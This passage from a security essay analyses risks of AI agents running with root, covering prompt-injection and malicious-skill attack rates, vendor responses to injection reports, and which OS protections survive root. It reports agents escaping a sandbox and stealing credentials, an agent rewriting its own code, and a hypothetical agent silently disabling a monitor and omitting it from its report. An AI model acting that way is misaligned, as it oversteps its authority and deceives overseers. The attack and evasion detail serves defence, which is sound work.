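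The mix of attacks matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 of the 169 attacks in *LivePI*, and 15 of those came through group chat. Without group chat, its failure rate falls to 3 in 154, or about 2%. If each of the five channels counts equally, the rate is about 30%. Each figure is correct for a particular mix of attacks, but nobody knows what mix the agent on the update server will face.

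The software around the model matters too. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation*, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 8% of the tests of moving to other machines on the network when it ran in OpenClaw, and in 67% when it ran in KimiClaw.

Papers also sometimes misreport the figures they cite. Zheng and colleagues give 17% as the average defence rate over all 47 scenarios, but that figure is for sandbox escape alone. The six models' overall blocking rates average about 45%.

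The order of the models is more stable than the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best wherever it appeared in the table, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K2.5 in both tests they shared. An owner choosing between these models could reasonably use this order, though the makers update their models often. The percentages aren't the chance that an agent will come to harm in a given month, because that also depends on how often someone tries.

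### Malicious extensions and malware

An attacker can also take over the agent through its software. In this case, whoever wrote the malicious code intends the harm, and they must either get the code installed or already have some access to the machine.

Agents such as OpenClaw can install *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach the agent a new task. The instructions in a malicious skill can mislead the model, an attack that *ASTELD* (2026) calls guidance injection. This works because the agent treats skill descriptions and tool output as authoritative. A malicious skill can also attack through its scripts, which run directly on the host and which the model may never inspect. If the runtime has root, so do the scripts, and the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the operating system to gain root access.

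In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, malicious skills caused the intended harm in 55% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. These rates apply once the skill is installed, so they leave out the difficulty of persuading an owner to install it. The researchers also gave the most vulnerable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a checklist to work through before acting. Malicious skills still succeeded in 64% of attempts, because their scripts ran without going through the model's reasoning. The test doesn't depend on root, since an ordinary account with the right logins can send an email or issue a refund.

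The number of malicious skills in circulation is hard to estimate. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. Only one of the three had detected more than 80% of the flagged skills, and all three agreed on 0.69% of them, partly because the scanners look for different things, such as bundled malware or misleading instructions. An owner who relies on a single scanner would therefore miss much of what the others report.

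The malicious code may also be in ordinary software. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and released a malicious version. When someone installed it, a script downloaded a remote-control program for the victim's operating system. Zheng and colleagues report that this affected machines running OpenClaw. A human administrator could have installed the same version with the same consequences, but the update agent's job is to install new versions every night as root, with nobody watching, so the script would start with full control of the server.

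Flaws in the runtime let an attacker skip the installation and take over the agent without having to manipulate the model. Early versions of OpenClaw didn't require a login for requests that came from the machine itself. Zheng and colleagues report that with this flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253, a victim who clicked on a crafted link would leak an access token, and the attacker could then control the agent and run any code on the host. They also report that the security journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, with the keys and tokens in their configuration files exposed.

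Root makes the most difference when the attacker already has a limited foothold on the machine. Shan and colleagues include such an attacker in their threat model, one with an ordinary account who can write files, change that account's settings and leave scripts in folders that the agent searches. An agent running under the same account gives the attacker little new beyond the agent's passwords and connections. If the agent runs as root and runs one of those scripts, the attacker gains complete control of the machine. If the attacker already has root, the agent's root rights add nothing on that machine.

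### Exceeding the task

An agent may also cause harm without an outsider's involvement. If it is good at pursuing the goal its owner gave it but ignores the limits the owner had in mind, it may come up with harmful ways to reach that goal.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. According to Tunguz, an investor who wrote about the incident, the engineers told the agents to solve a set of problems, and the agents left their sandbox, found a weakness in a computer system, stole passwords and entered a production database.

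Tunguz compares this with specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves a goal as literally stated but not as its makers meant it. The comparison explains how an instruction to do well on a test could lead to an attack. It doesn't show whether the agents understood that they had exceeded their authority, but a defender can tell that the sandbox failed without knowing this.

According to Tunguz, the agents broke in through a vulnerability and stolen passwords, so nobody had to give them root on the machines they attacked. Removing an agent's root rights on its own host would therefore not rule out this kind of harm, since the agent may find access elsewhere.

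Root lets an agent remove obstacles on its own host that would otherwise stop it. Suppose the owner of an update server tells the agent to install every update by morning, but a monitoring program keeps locking a file that an update has to replace. Without root, the agent could only report the problem. With root, it could shut down the monitoring program and finish the job. Its morning report might then truthfully list every update as installed without mentioning the shutdown.

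Smaller departures from the task are easier to test for. Shan and colleagues gave agents simple jobs, such as reading one named file, and checked whether they also looked through neighbouring folders or contacted the network. They conclude that agents may do more than a task requires even when nobody is attacking them. On Shlegeris's desktop, the agent upgraded the kernel without being asked and made an error in doing so. Exceeding the task and making errors call for different remedies, because a more capable agent might have done the upgrade correctly, but Shlegeris still wouldn't have asked for it.

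### Fallible or already compromised

Designers have to decide which of these causes their threat model covers. Goel assumes a benign but fallible agent and sound infrastructure, while designers at the other extreme treat the model as a potential attacker or assume that an injection has already succeeded.

Goel's assumption fits error and prompt injection well. It attributes the risk to excess authority, which draws attention to things an owner can change. Two of his scenarios require neither root nor malice on the agent's part. In one, an agent runs in a restricted container but can start automated workflows, and those workflows run elsewhere with production passwords and the right to deploy software. In the other, a company's assistant has wider access than the employees who use it, so an employee can ask it for documents they couldn't open themselves.

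His experiment partly supports this emphasis. When he gave the agent untrusted commands to run in an environment that held secrets, it exposed the secrets in all ten runs. When he removed the secrets from the environment, it exposed none and still completed its task every time. He used one model and artificial scenarios, and he doesn't say in the paper whether the tools ran as root.

The assumption leaves out most of the takeovers described above, because Goel excludes both malicious skills, which change the agent's code, and bugs in the agent's software, such as CVE-2026-25253. It also doesn't fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face well. They may have been benign in the sense that nobody trained them to attack the company, but "fallible" suggests a slip, and these agents left a sandbox, stole passwords and entered a database as successive steps towards the goal they had been given.

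The premise that the infrastructure works as designed is also harder to rely on when an agent has root, because the agent may make it false during the task. An agent without administrator rights generally can't change the firewall, the logs or the boot process, so a designer can treat them as fixed, but an agent with root can change all of them by mistake. Shlegeris's desktop worked as designed until his agent edited the boot settings, and a monitoring program on the update server would work as designed until the agent stopped it.

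Assuming full compromise avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The designer asks what the agent could reach if an attacker controlled it completely, and the answer covers access under all four causes. But under this assumption, measures that only make harm less likely have no value. A model that resists nearly every malicious email counts as no better than one that obeys one in five. A warning before an irreversible command also counts for nothing because an attacker would ignore it, even though it might well make an agent that was making a mistake stop and ask.

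Imagining an attacker can also lead designers to protect the wrong things. Attackers usually want something, such as data, money or continued access, so a designer with them in mind will guard passwords and outgoing connections. An agent that does harm by mistake has no such aims. A thief who controlled Shlegeris's desktop would have had good reason to keep it running, but the computer no longer started, and Shlegeris needed a way to restore it.

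## Whether manipulating a root agent counts as a vulnerability

Suppose a stranger sends an email that leads an agent to run a command as root. Under the sorting rule for bug reports, whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the attacker gained. The stranger could only put text in an inbox before the attack and can now change almost anything on the machine, so this counts as a vulnerability. It would not count if the attacker already had administrator rights, because they would have gained nothing.

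Whether manipulating a root agent counts as a vulnerability depends on who manipulates it, because the rule is about changes in what the attacker can do. Here the attacker is the person who wrote the email. The agent's own privileges did not change, since its process ran under user ID 0 all along, and the kernel would register no elevation of privilege.

| Who manipulates the agent | Before | Afterwards | Gain on that machine |
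|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Root | Root | None |
| Another administrator of the machine | Root | Root | None |
| Someone with an ordinary account there | That account's files and programs | Root | Nearly the whole machine |
| The author of an email or web page | No access | Commands run as root | Nearly the whole machine |

The convention's own reasoning therefore doesn't justify ruling out an attack by a stranger as a vulnerability. Neither does the impossibility claim, because it concerns attackers who can already alter whatever enforces a defence. A stranger can't alter anything on the machine until the agent obeys, so a defence that works before then isn't futile.

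### Hardy's compiler

A stranger who manipulates a root agent is using it as a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Its engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

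Hardy found it hard to say which line of code was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its licence. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but there were other sensitive files in the directory, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to send output there. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one set of rights from the user and another from its licence, and no way to specify to the operating system which set to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two sets, but some applications soon needed more than two.

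Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability in his sense both identifies a file and authorises the program holding it to use that file, unlike Linux capabilities, which are units of root power. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file unless the user already held one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition, for a programming language, of freedom from confused deputy attacks. The software security company Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

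An agent with root is harder to protect than the compiler. Tymshare's user could choose which file the compiler wrote to, but the compiler's code determined what it did with the file. Text that an agent reads can influence both which file it uses and which operation it performs. The compiler's engineers also knew which file name came from the user, whereas an agent's model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email together. Once the model has produced a tool call, the runtime has no basis for telling a manipulated call from an intended one, as *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) points out. A system call for choosing between two sets of rights would therefore be of little use, because the runtime can't determine whose request it is carrying out.

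Capabilities would still help if the task were narrow. An agent with capabilities only for the web server's files could not open the customer database, whatever instructions it received by email. But an agent that maintains the whole machine would need capabilities for most of it. The stranger would then only have to persuade the agent to use one of the owner's capabilities, rather than supply one.

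### OpenClaw's case for closing such reports

OpenClaw's central program is its gateway, which checks who is connecting, receives messages and passes on the agent's commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one operator per gateway, or one team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings on the host counts as a trusted operator. This fits the sorting rule, since such a person could already direct the agent.

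Under this model, OpenClaw takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the injected text also gets past a policy, a login check, a sandbox or another documented boundary. It does not consider its default of running host commands without approval a vulnerability in itself, and calls that default "intentional UX". It advises owners to "assume the model can be manipulated", and so to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where the agent can act, and to rely on the model last.

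The case for this policy is strong. OpenClaw warns owners that prompt injection is unsolved and that system prompt instructions are only soft guidance, and it never promised that the model would resist manipulation. It refers owners who want firm limits to tool policies, command approvals, sandboxes and lists of permitted senders, all of which they may switch off. If an owner read this and gave the agent unrestricted root access, the agent's susceptibility to manipulation was consistent with what the project had described.

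There is also no specific flaw to patch. In the email example, the mail tool fetched a message, the model produced a valid tool call and the shell ran it, all as designed. The maintainers could block the wording of that email, but the attacker would try another. They could stop the agent from running commands, but many owners install it to do that. The maintainers also can't retrain the model if another company makes it.

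Vojtěšek argued that promising a boundary between administrator and kernel would mislead people, and so would promising to stop prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* reports that published attacks have succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading defences once attackers adapted to them.

OpenClaw has plenty of flaws that its maintainers can fix. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories for the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned connections to the gateway, 119 concerned the handling of incoming messages, and only 11 concerned the text that the model processes. The project's policy is to close reports that show only prompt injection, so the last figure isn't evidence that prompt injection is rare.

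OpenClaw's position is weaker when the hostile text comes from someone who never messages the agent. The "one trusted operator" is the person who gives the agent orders, and that person hasn't agreed to trust whoever wrote a web page the agent reads. OpenClaw itself warns that web pages, emails and documents can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can message the agent.

OpenClaw's default settings do less to protect against hostile content, such as a malicious web page, than against unwanted senders. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own host, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and only approved groups have access. A sandbox would limit what a manipulated agent could do, but the owner has to turn it on. A default installation therefore depends mainly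 on the model to resist a hostile web page, although OpenClaw advises owners to rely on the model last.

### Two reports that OpenClaw accepted

OpenClaw does accept some reports of attacks that begin with a prompt injection. Its agents can use a tool that changes the gateway's settings, and a guard is supposed to stop the model from changing those reserved for the operator. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), the guard did not cover several reserved settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's login settings, so a manipulated model could change them permanently. OpenClaw rated the flaw medium because an outsider could not use it to take over the gateway directly without logging in.

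A similar advisory, this time rated high severity, followed in May 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the developers had kept a list of forbidden settings by hand and had not kept it up to date as they added new settings. A manipulated model could change how the agent ran commands or where it sent credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. The developers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, and the guard now refuses changes to any others. The advisory treats this as a vulnerability because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal".

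OpenClaw accepted these reports because it had promised to keep the model away from particular settings, and its developers could repair the guard that failed. A report that OpenClaw would close could involve the same stranger sending the same kind of email.

The guard is less useful if the agent can run any command as root, because the agent could probably skip the settings tool and edit the settings file through the shell. It is more useful when the owner has confined the agent's commands to a sandbox but left the settings tool available, because without the guard a manipulated model could use that tool to switch the sandbox off.

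### Microsoft's promise about the agent workspace

Microsoft has made a broader promise about Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that operates a user's applications and files. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that the agent will run under its own standard account in a contained "agent workspace". Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, which the company will defend under its servicing criteria.

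Microsoft would therefore intend to fix a flaw that let the agent cross one of those boundaries, provided the flaw was severe enough. The promise doesn't clearly cover an email that gets the agent to misuse a file it is allowed to open, because the agent would cross no boundary. Microsoft warns that this kind of manipulation could lead to stolen data or installed malware. The harm could be considerable, since the preview gives the agent access to some of the user's common folders, such as Documents and Desktop.

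Both companies plan for a model that attackers can manipulate, and both are prepared to repair the barriers around it. The main difference is that Microsoft runs its agent inside the workspace by default, while OpenClaw leaves sandboxing to the owner. Microsoft's promise also assumes that the agent has a standard account. If an owner gave it administrator rights, the usual exclusion for administrators would apply.

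### Anthropic's refusal and Google's changing answers

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a report on extensions that let Anthropic's Claude desktop application use other programs and services. The researchers put instructions in a calendar entry, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to an extension that could run commands, and the commands ran without a confirmation prompt. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

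Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Users choose which extensions to install, and the extensions run with the user's permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with them as with any other third-party software.

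LayerX describes the extensions as having "full system privileges", but Anthropic's account is more precise. An extension running with an ordinary user's permissions doesn't have root, though it can still read that user's files and stored credentials. Anthropic is also right that its users had agreed to let a program run commands.

But its comparison with third-party software doesn't fit this attack very well. Choosing software carefully protects users from malicious extensions, whereas here the extensions worked as intended and the hostile instructions came from the calendar. A user may sensibly allow one extension to read a calendar and another to run commands without realising that this lets whoever writes a calendar entry choose the commands. LayerX argues that Claude should ask for informed consent at least once before it passes calendar data to such a tool. This would not stop every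 manipulation, but Anthropic could make this specific change, so this case is less hopeless than prompt injection in general.

Google's decisions about Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI agents, are less consistent. Google released it on 18 November 2025, and the AI security company Mindgard reported a flaw the next day. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), a malicious project could make the agent change a settings file outside the project's folder. Antigravity would then run the attacker's commands with the user's rights every time it started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it.

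Google closed the report within about two days as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and referred Mindgard to a page of known issues. Google had written there that prompt injection could make the agent run commands, but it invited new reports if the attack worked with automatic execution switched off. Mindgard replied that its attack worked with that setting off. It also worked with the agent's access to files outside the project disabled. On 25 November Google told Mindgard, through the reopened report, that it had filed a bug with the product team.

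Google could argue that the user had marked the project as trusted. Mindgard answers that this means little, because Antigravity's agent works only in projects marked as trusted. Even if the user did trust the project, that trust covered only one project, while the attacker gained control over every later session. On Mindgard's account, two settings had also failed to work as described, so Google's first decision was hard to defend even by Google's own reasoning.

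A company may refuse a report about a problem it intends to fix, as Google's other known issues show. Willison (2025) noted that Google's page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as issues the company was working on, although researchers could no longer claim a reward for reporting them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported several of Antigravity's flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the program on which Google based it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how he found the same flaws still present in Antigravity.

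Google accepted another report about the same program more readily. In January 2026, Pillar Security reported a way around Strict Mode, a setting that limits network access, prevents the agent from writing outside the project and confines its commands to a sandbox. According to The Hacker News' *Google Patches Antigravity IDE Flaw* (2026), Antigravity's file-search tool didn't check its input carefully enough, so injected text could make the tool run a program outside those restrictions. Google had fixed the flaw by the end of February. The attack again relied on manipulating the agent, but it bypassed restrictions that Google had explicitly promised, and there was a faulty check to repair.

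The companies' decisions to accept or refuse these reports depended more on whether the vendor had promised to prevent the attack and could identify something to repair than on what the attacker gained. The calendar attack and the Strict Mode attack both let an outsider run programs on the user's machine, but the companies responded to them differently.

When an administrator attacks their own machine, these considerations agree with the sorting rule, because the attacker gains nothing and Microsoft hasn't promised to prevent the attack. They conflict when a stranger manipulates a root agent. The vendor can reasonably say that it never promised to stop the stranger, but it can't argue that the stranger already controlled the machine.

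This approach lets vendors reduce the number of flaws that count as vulnerabilities by promising less. It is easier to accept when the product offers a usable alternative with firm limits and explains clearly what the owner gives up by declining it. Mindgard found that Antigravity users had to give up the protection to use the agent at all, which makes the approach harder to accept in that case.

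### Fixes, responsibility and risk

When a vendor classifies a report as "not a vulnerability", it means that the vendor doesn't intend to fix the reported problem under its current rules. The vendor may later change that decision, as Google's decisions about Antigravity show.

Responsibility for the harm is a separate question. The stranger who wrote the email is to blame for the attack, but several other people could have prevented it. The update server's owner decided to give the agent root and to keep the customer database on the same machine. The runtime's developers decided whether commands need approval by default and whether text from an email can lead directly to shell commands. The model's developer had some influence over how often the model follows instructions in such text.

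Anthropic and OpenClaw leave much of the responsibility with the user. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the calendar attack, told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer. His proposal is sensible because no single party controls every layer. A warning in the documentation can fairly shift some responsibility to an owner who understands it and has a practical alternative, but much less to someone who clicked through a dialog because the product would not work otherwise.

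The risk depends on how often people attack the agent, how often they succeed and what the agent can reach. OpenClaw cites a 2026 competition in which participants made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, but even the lower rate would matter if attempts were frequent. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

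Real attempts aren't independent, and most emails aren't attacks, so this is only an illustration. The competition's results may also understate the danger to the update server, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Nobody watches the server at night, so an attack could do its damage without the agent hiding anything.

The possible damage varies even more between installations. One successful email could expose every customer's records on the update server, while the owner of a well-isolated disposable virtual machine might lose a few minutes. OpenClaw would close a report about the injection alone in either case.

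## Which protections on the machine hold against root

If a stranger's email gets the agent to run commands, those commands run with root rights, and the owner of the update server can rely only on protections that root can't remove. To find them, the owner must identify the component that enforces each protection and check whether root can change that component. This check applies Anderson's tamper-proof requirement to each protection separately.

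### Protections that root can remove

File permissions do not hold against root. The Linux kernel enforces them for other users but exempts root. On Windows, a file's access list can leave administrators out, but ADMIN Magazine's *Cordoned Off* points out that administrators can change the access rights on other users' files at any time. Giving the customer database its own account therefore protects it from ordinary programs but not from an agent with root.

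Linux can also mark a file as append-only, so that programs can add to it but can't change its existing contents. Pirch and colleagues recommend append-only or tamper-evident storage for agents' logs. However, the Linux manual lists control of this mark among root's capabilities, so root can remove it and rewrite the log. The mark would still prevent an agent from overwriting the log by accident.

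The agent's own safeguards are weaker still, because an ordinary program, the agent's runtime, enforces them. It shows the approval prompts and reads the policy file that lists forbidden commands. If the shell it starts has root, a command in that shell can edit the policy file, replace the runtime's code or alter its memory while it runs. Moving the runtime to another account wouldn't help, since root can do the same to any account's programs.

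Root can also stop monitoring programs on the same host. On Windows, Protected Process Light shields antivirus programs and some system services from other processes. But Microsoft defines its goal as protection against processes without administrator rights, and by default doesn't issue security updates for ways to bypass it.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues tested how well the protections built into four open-source agents work against an attacker who has no access to the host. OpenClaw prioritizes features. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of the same idea and runs many of its tools in a restricted environment. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, made by Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic from outside the agent.

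The team installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to the same snapshot before every attack. They mostly kept the recommended default settings, but switched on Nanobot's optional sandbox, as its documentation advises. The agents used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Instead of relying on the agent's report, the team used small monitoring programs in the kernel to detect the event the attacker wanted, such as a write to a protected file. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of up to three attempts. Eleven of the sixteen attacks came from someone who could message the agent, and the other five used a malicious skill.

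The table shows how many attacks of each kind succeeded. A dash with a number means that some attacks didn't apply because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent runs tools | 2 | 2 | 0 (– 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 (– 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox around code, settings and credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
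| Limits on outside communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 (– 1) | 0 (– 1) | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 (– 4) | 7 (– 1) | 11 |

In all four agents, file access control ran at the same privilege level as input processing. An attacker who takes over the code that handles a stranger's message can therefore change the code that decides whether the agent may open a file. In an operating system, the kernel makes this decision, and an ordinary process can't alter the kernel. On OpenClaw, someone who could message the agent got it to replace part of its own source code, which removed security measures after the next restart.

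NemoClaw's results show how much it matters where protections are enforced. Its container and external filter stopped attackers from changing the agent's code or settings, reading stored credentials, or making the agent fetch an arbitrary web address. Inside the container, where nothing separated one user or skill from another, all five isolation attacks succeeded, and attackers could erase the logs.

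IronClaw had better protections, but they didn't cover everything. Its sandbox covers tools that the runtime calls directly, but not those it reaches through a separate tool server. It also has a list of permitted web addresses for sandboxed tools, yet the agent fetched an address the attacker chose. Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's low total of successful attacks to its security-minded design and its smaller set of features. The smaller feature set may explain much of the low total, because four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, and seven attacks also succeeded against Nanobot with its sandbox on.

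Some of these failures are attacks by one user on another, which OpenClaw does not promise to prevent because it assumes one trusted operator per gateway. If the owner is the only person messaging the agent, such a request could reach it only if someone planted it in text the agent reads.

The choice of model also mattered more than the paper's conclusion suggests. All sixteen attacks on OpenClaw had originally succeeded, but only five did when the team repeated them with GPT-5.5, although the team didn't adapt its prompts to the new model as a real attacker might. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 resisted just one of the seven attacks that had worked before. The study is good evidence that these runtimes enforce little by themselves, but the original success rate on OpenClaw doesn't hold for every model.

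The study didn't test root access itself, which would remove some of the protections that worked. Root access would also have made the researchers' monitor unreliable, because the monitor ran in the kernel of the agent's virtual machine, where a root process could have switched it off.

### Root with fewer powers

Linux can run a process as user ID 0 while withholding some of root's capabilities. The owner of the update server could start the agent without the capabilities to load kernel modules and turn off auditing, and the kernel would refuse both. A process that gives up a capability can normally regain it only by running a program that confers it, and the bounding set limits which capabilities a process can gain this way.

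An agent may be able to use its remaining capabilities to gain the missing ones. For example, an agent that can't load a module but can alter other programs' memory could take over a program that is allowed to load one. Even without any capabilities, a process with user ID 0 owns most system files, and the kernel lets owners write to their own files, so it could change a program that the machine later runs with full rights.

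User namespaces avoid the ownership problem by giving a process two user IDs. According to the Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have ID 0 inside a namespace and an ordinary ID outside it. If the owner maps root inside the namespace to user 100000 outside, the agent appears to be root and has full privileges over resources that belong to the namespace, such as its hostname. But when the agent opens a file on the host, the kernel translates its ID to 100000 and applies the usual permission checks. The kernel allows operations that affect the whole machine, such as loading a kernel module or setting the clock, only for processes with privileges in the original namespace.

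This depends on the mapping. If the owner maps root inside to root outside, the agent keeps root's ownership of files. Before version 5.12, Linux also had a bug that let a process inside use such a mapping to create a program whose capabilities took effect outside. The other weakness is the shared kernel, since an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can escape under any mapping.

User namespaces suit an agent that builds and tests software, but they are a poor fit for the update server. The owner installed the agent there to replace the host's system files, and it couldn't do that with root mapped to an ordinary user.

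Mandatory access control can be more selective. The kernel checks each request against a central policy as well as the ordinary permissions, and the policy can restrict even root. SELinux and AppArmor are the best-known such systems on Linux. A policy could let the agent replace the web server's files but forbid it to open the customer database. This works only if the policy covers every program the agent starts and prevents the agent from changing the policy or the settings that load it at startup.

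Such a policy is hard to write for a maintenance job. Software packages often run scripts during installation and can replace almost any program on the machine. If the policy lets the agent install any package, the agent can replace a program that runs outside the policy's limits and use it to read the database. A policy narrow enough to prevent this would leave some updates to a person or a more restricted program.

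The enforcer can also have flaws. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) describes nine vulnerabilities in AppArmor that the security company Qualys found. On a host without containers, an attacker needed an ordinary account with a password and a privileged program that could be tricked into helping. With these, the attacker could remove the policies that confined other programs and, in some configurations, become root. An attack from a hostile container image didn't require the privileged program. Ubuntu considered an escape from a container theoretically possible, but nobody had demonstrated one.

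Windows Defender Application Control restricts which programs can run on Windows. Microsoft commits to fixing bypasses, except those that require administrative rights, so the feature offers little assurance against an agent that has those rights.

### Protecting the kernel and the startup process

All of these limits depend on the kernel, so they fail if root can alter it. Linux 5.4 introduced kernel lockdown to prevent this. The Linux manual's *kernel_lockdown(7)* explains that lockdown blocks direct access to the kernel's memory and several ways of using hardware devices to alter it. Root can still load kernel modules, but generally only those with a valid signature. Lockdown also forbids unencrypted hibernation, which would write a copy of the kernel to disk.

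The running kernel enforces lockdown, so root might try to restart the machine with a different kernel or different settings. Secure Boot makes this harder. The firmware checks the signature of the software that starts the operating system, and on many machines Linux turns lockdown on automatically when it starts under Secure Boot. Root can't get around the check by editing that software on the disk, because the firmware would reject the altered version. But root could install an older version that has a known flaw and a valid signature, unless the manufacturer has revoked it.

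Lockdown and Secure Boot protect the kernel, but the owner of the update server values other things more. With both switched on, an agent with root can still read the customer database, delete the backups and stop the web server.

macOS goes further and protects much of the operating system's own software. Under System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, the kernel doesn't let root change protected system files or tamper with Apple's system processes. Someone has to restart the Mac in its recovery environment to switch the protection off. But Apple has to exempt some of its own programs, such as the one that installs system updates. If root can manipulate an exempt program, that program becomes a confused deputy, and Apple has repaired several flaws of this kind. The owner's documents, databases and most other companies' software remain within root's reach.

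Measured boot records what started and doesn't try to block anything. Before each component runs, the one before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the new component and sends it to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the hash with the value already in one of its registers:

*new value = H(old value, hash of the component)*

H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so root can't restore the expected value after an altered component has started. Another machine can request a signed copy of the register from the chip and compare it with the values of approved systems.

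The record covers only what the machine measured, so if the agent stops a monitoring program an hour after startup, the register normally stays the same. Legitimate kernel updates do change it. The update agent installs these regularly, so the owner would have to keep the list of approved values up to date, or the nightly job would raise false alarms.

### Secrets that the kernel can't read

Some protections are designed to hold even if root controls the kernel. Virtualization-based security (VBS) on Windows uses the hypervisor to divide a machine into levels of trust, with the Secure Kernel running at a higher level than the main kernel. Microsoft promises that code at a lower level can't read or alter private data at a higher one. In October 2024, it added explicit entries for the Secure Kernel and VBS to its list of security boundaries.

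Developers can use VBS to create an enclave, a protected area of memory inside an ordinary program. Microsoft's *Everything Old Is New Again* recommends enclaves for guarding data such as encryption keys against "even malicious administrators". The surrounding program can't read the enclave's memory. But an administrator may control that program, so the enclave's code has to treat all input from it as hostile.

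Microsoft describes an attack on enclaves that receive an encryption key from the surrounding program. Any program can load the enclave, and the enclave has no way to identify which one did, so an attacker who loads it first can supply their own key. The attacker could then read everything the enclave encrypted with that key. Microsoft therefore advises developers to generate secrets inside the enclave and release them only to a trusted party over a secure channel.

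Microsoft's *Windows Secure Kernel Mode Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes how an attacker with administrator rights could also get around VBS itself by replacing current Windows system files with outdated versions. The old files were genuine, but they could bring back flaws that Microsoft had already repaired. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-21302* records that Microsoft completed its mitigations in July 2025.

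SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports that the security company SafeBreach drew a broader conclusion from attacks of this type. SafeBreach argues, much as Landau does, that Microsoft's narrow definition of a boundary leaves systems open to administrators who downgrade parts of the kernel.

Hardware enclaves rely on the processor instead of a hypervisor. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the protected memory and prevents the host's kernel from reading it in usable form. It can also produce a signed statement of which code started inside (attestation). The owner's other systems can check this statement before sending the enclave any secrets.

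The hostile operating system still supplies the enclave's processor time, files and network connection, so it can stop the enclave or give it an old copy of a file. It may also infer secrets from side effects such as timing and memory access patterns, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data from enclaves this way. Flaws in the enclave's own code can also expose its secrets.

TDX and SEV-SNP protect a guest from the machine that hosts it, so they don't restrain an agent with root inside the guest. The owner would have to keep a secret in a separate enclave or guest to protect it from that agent.

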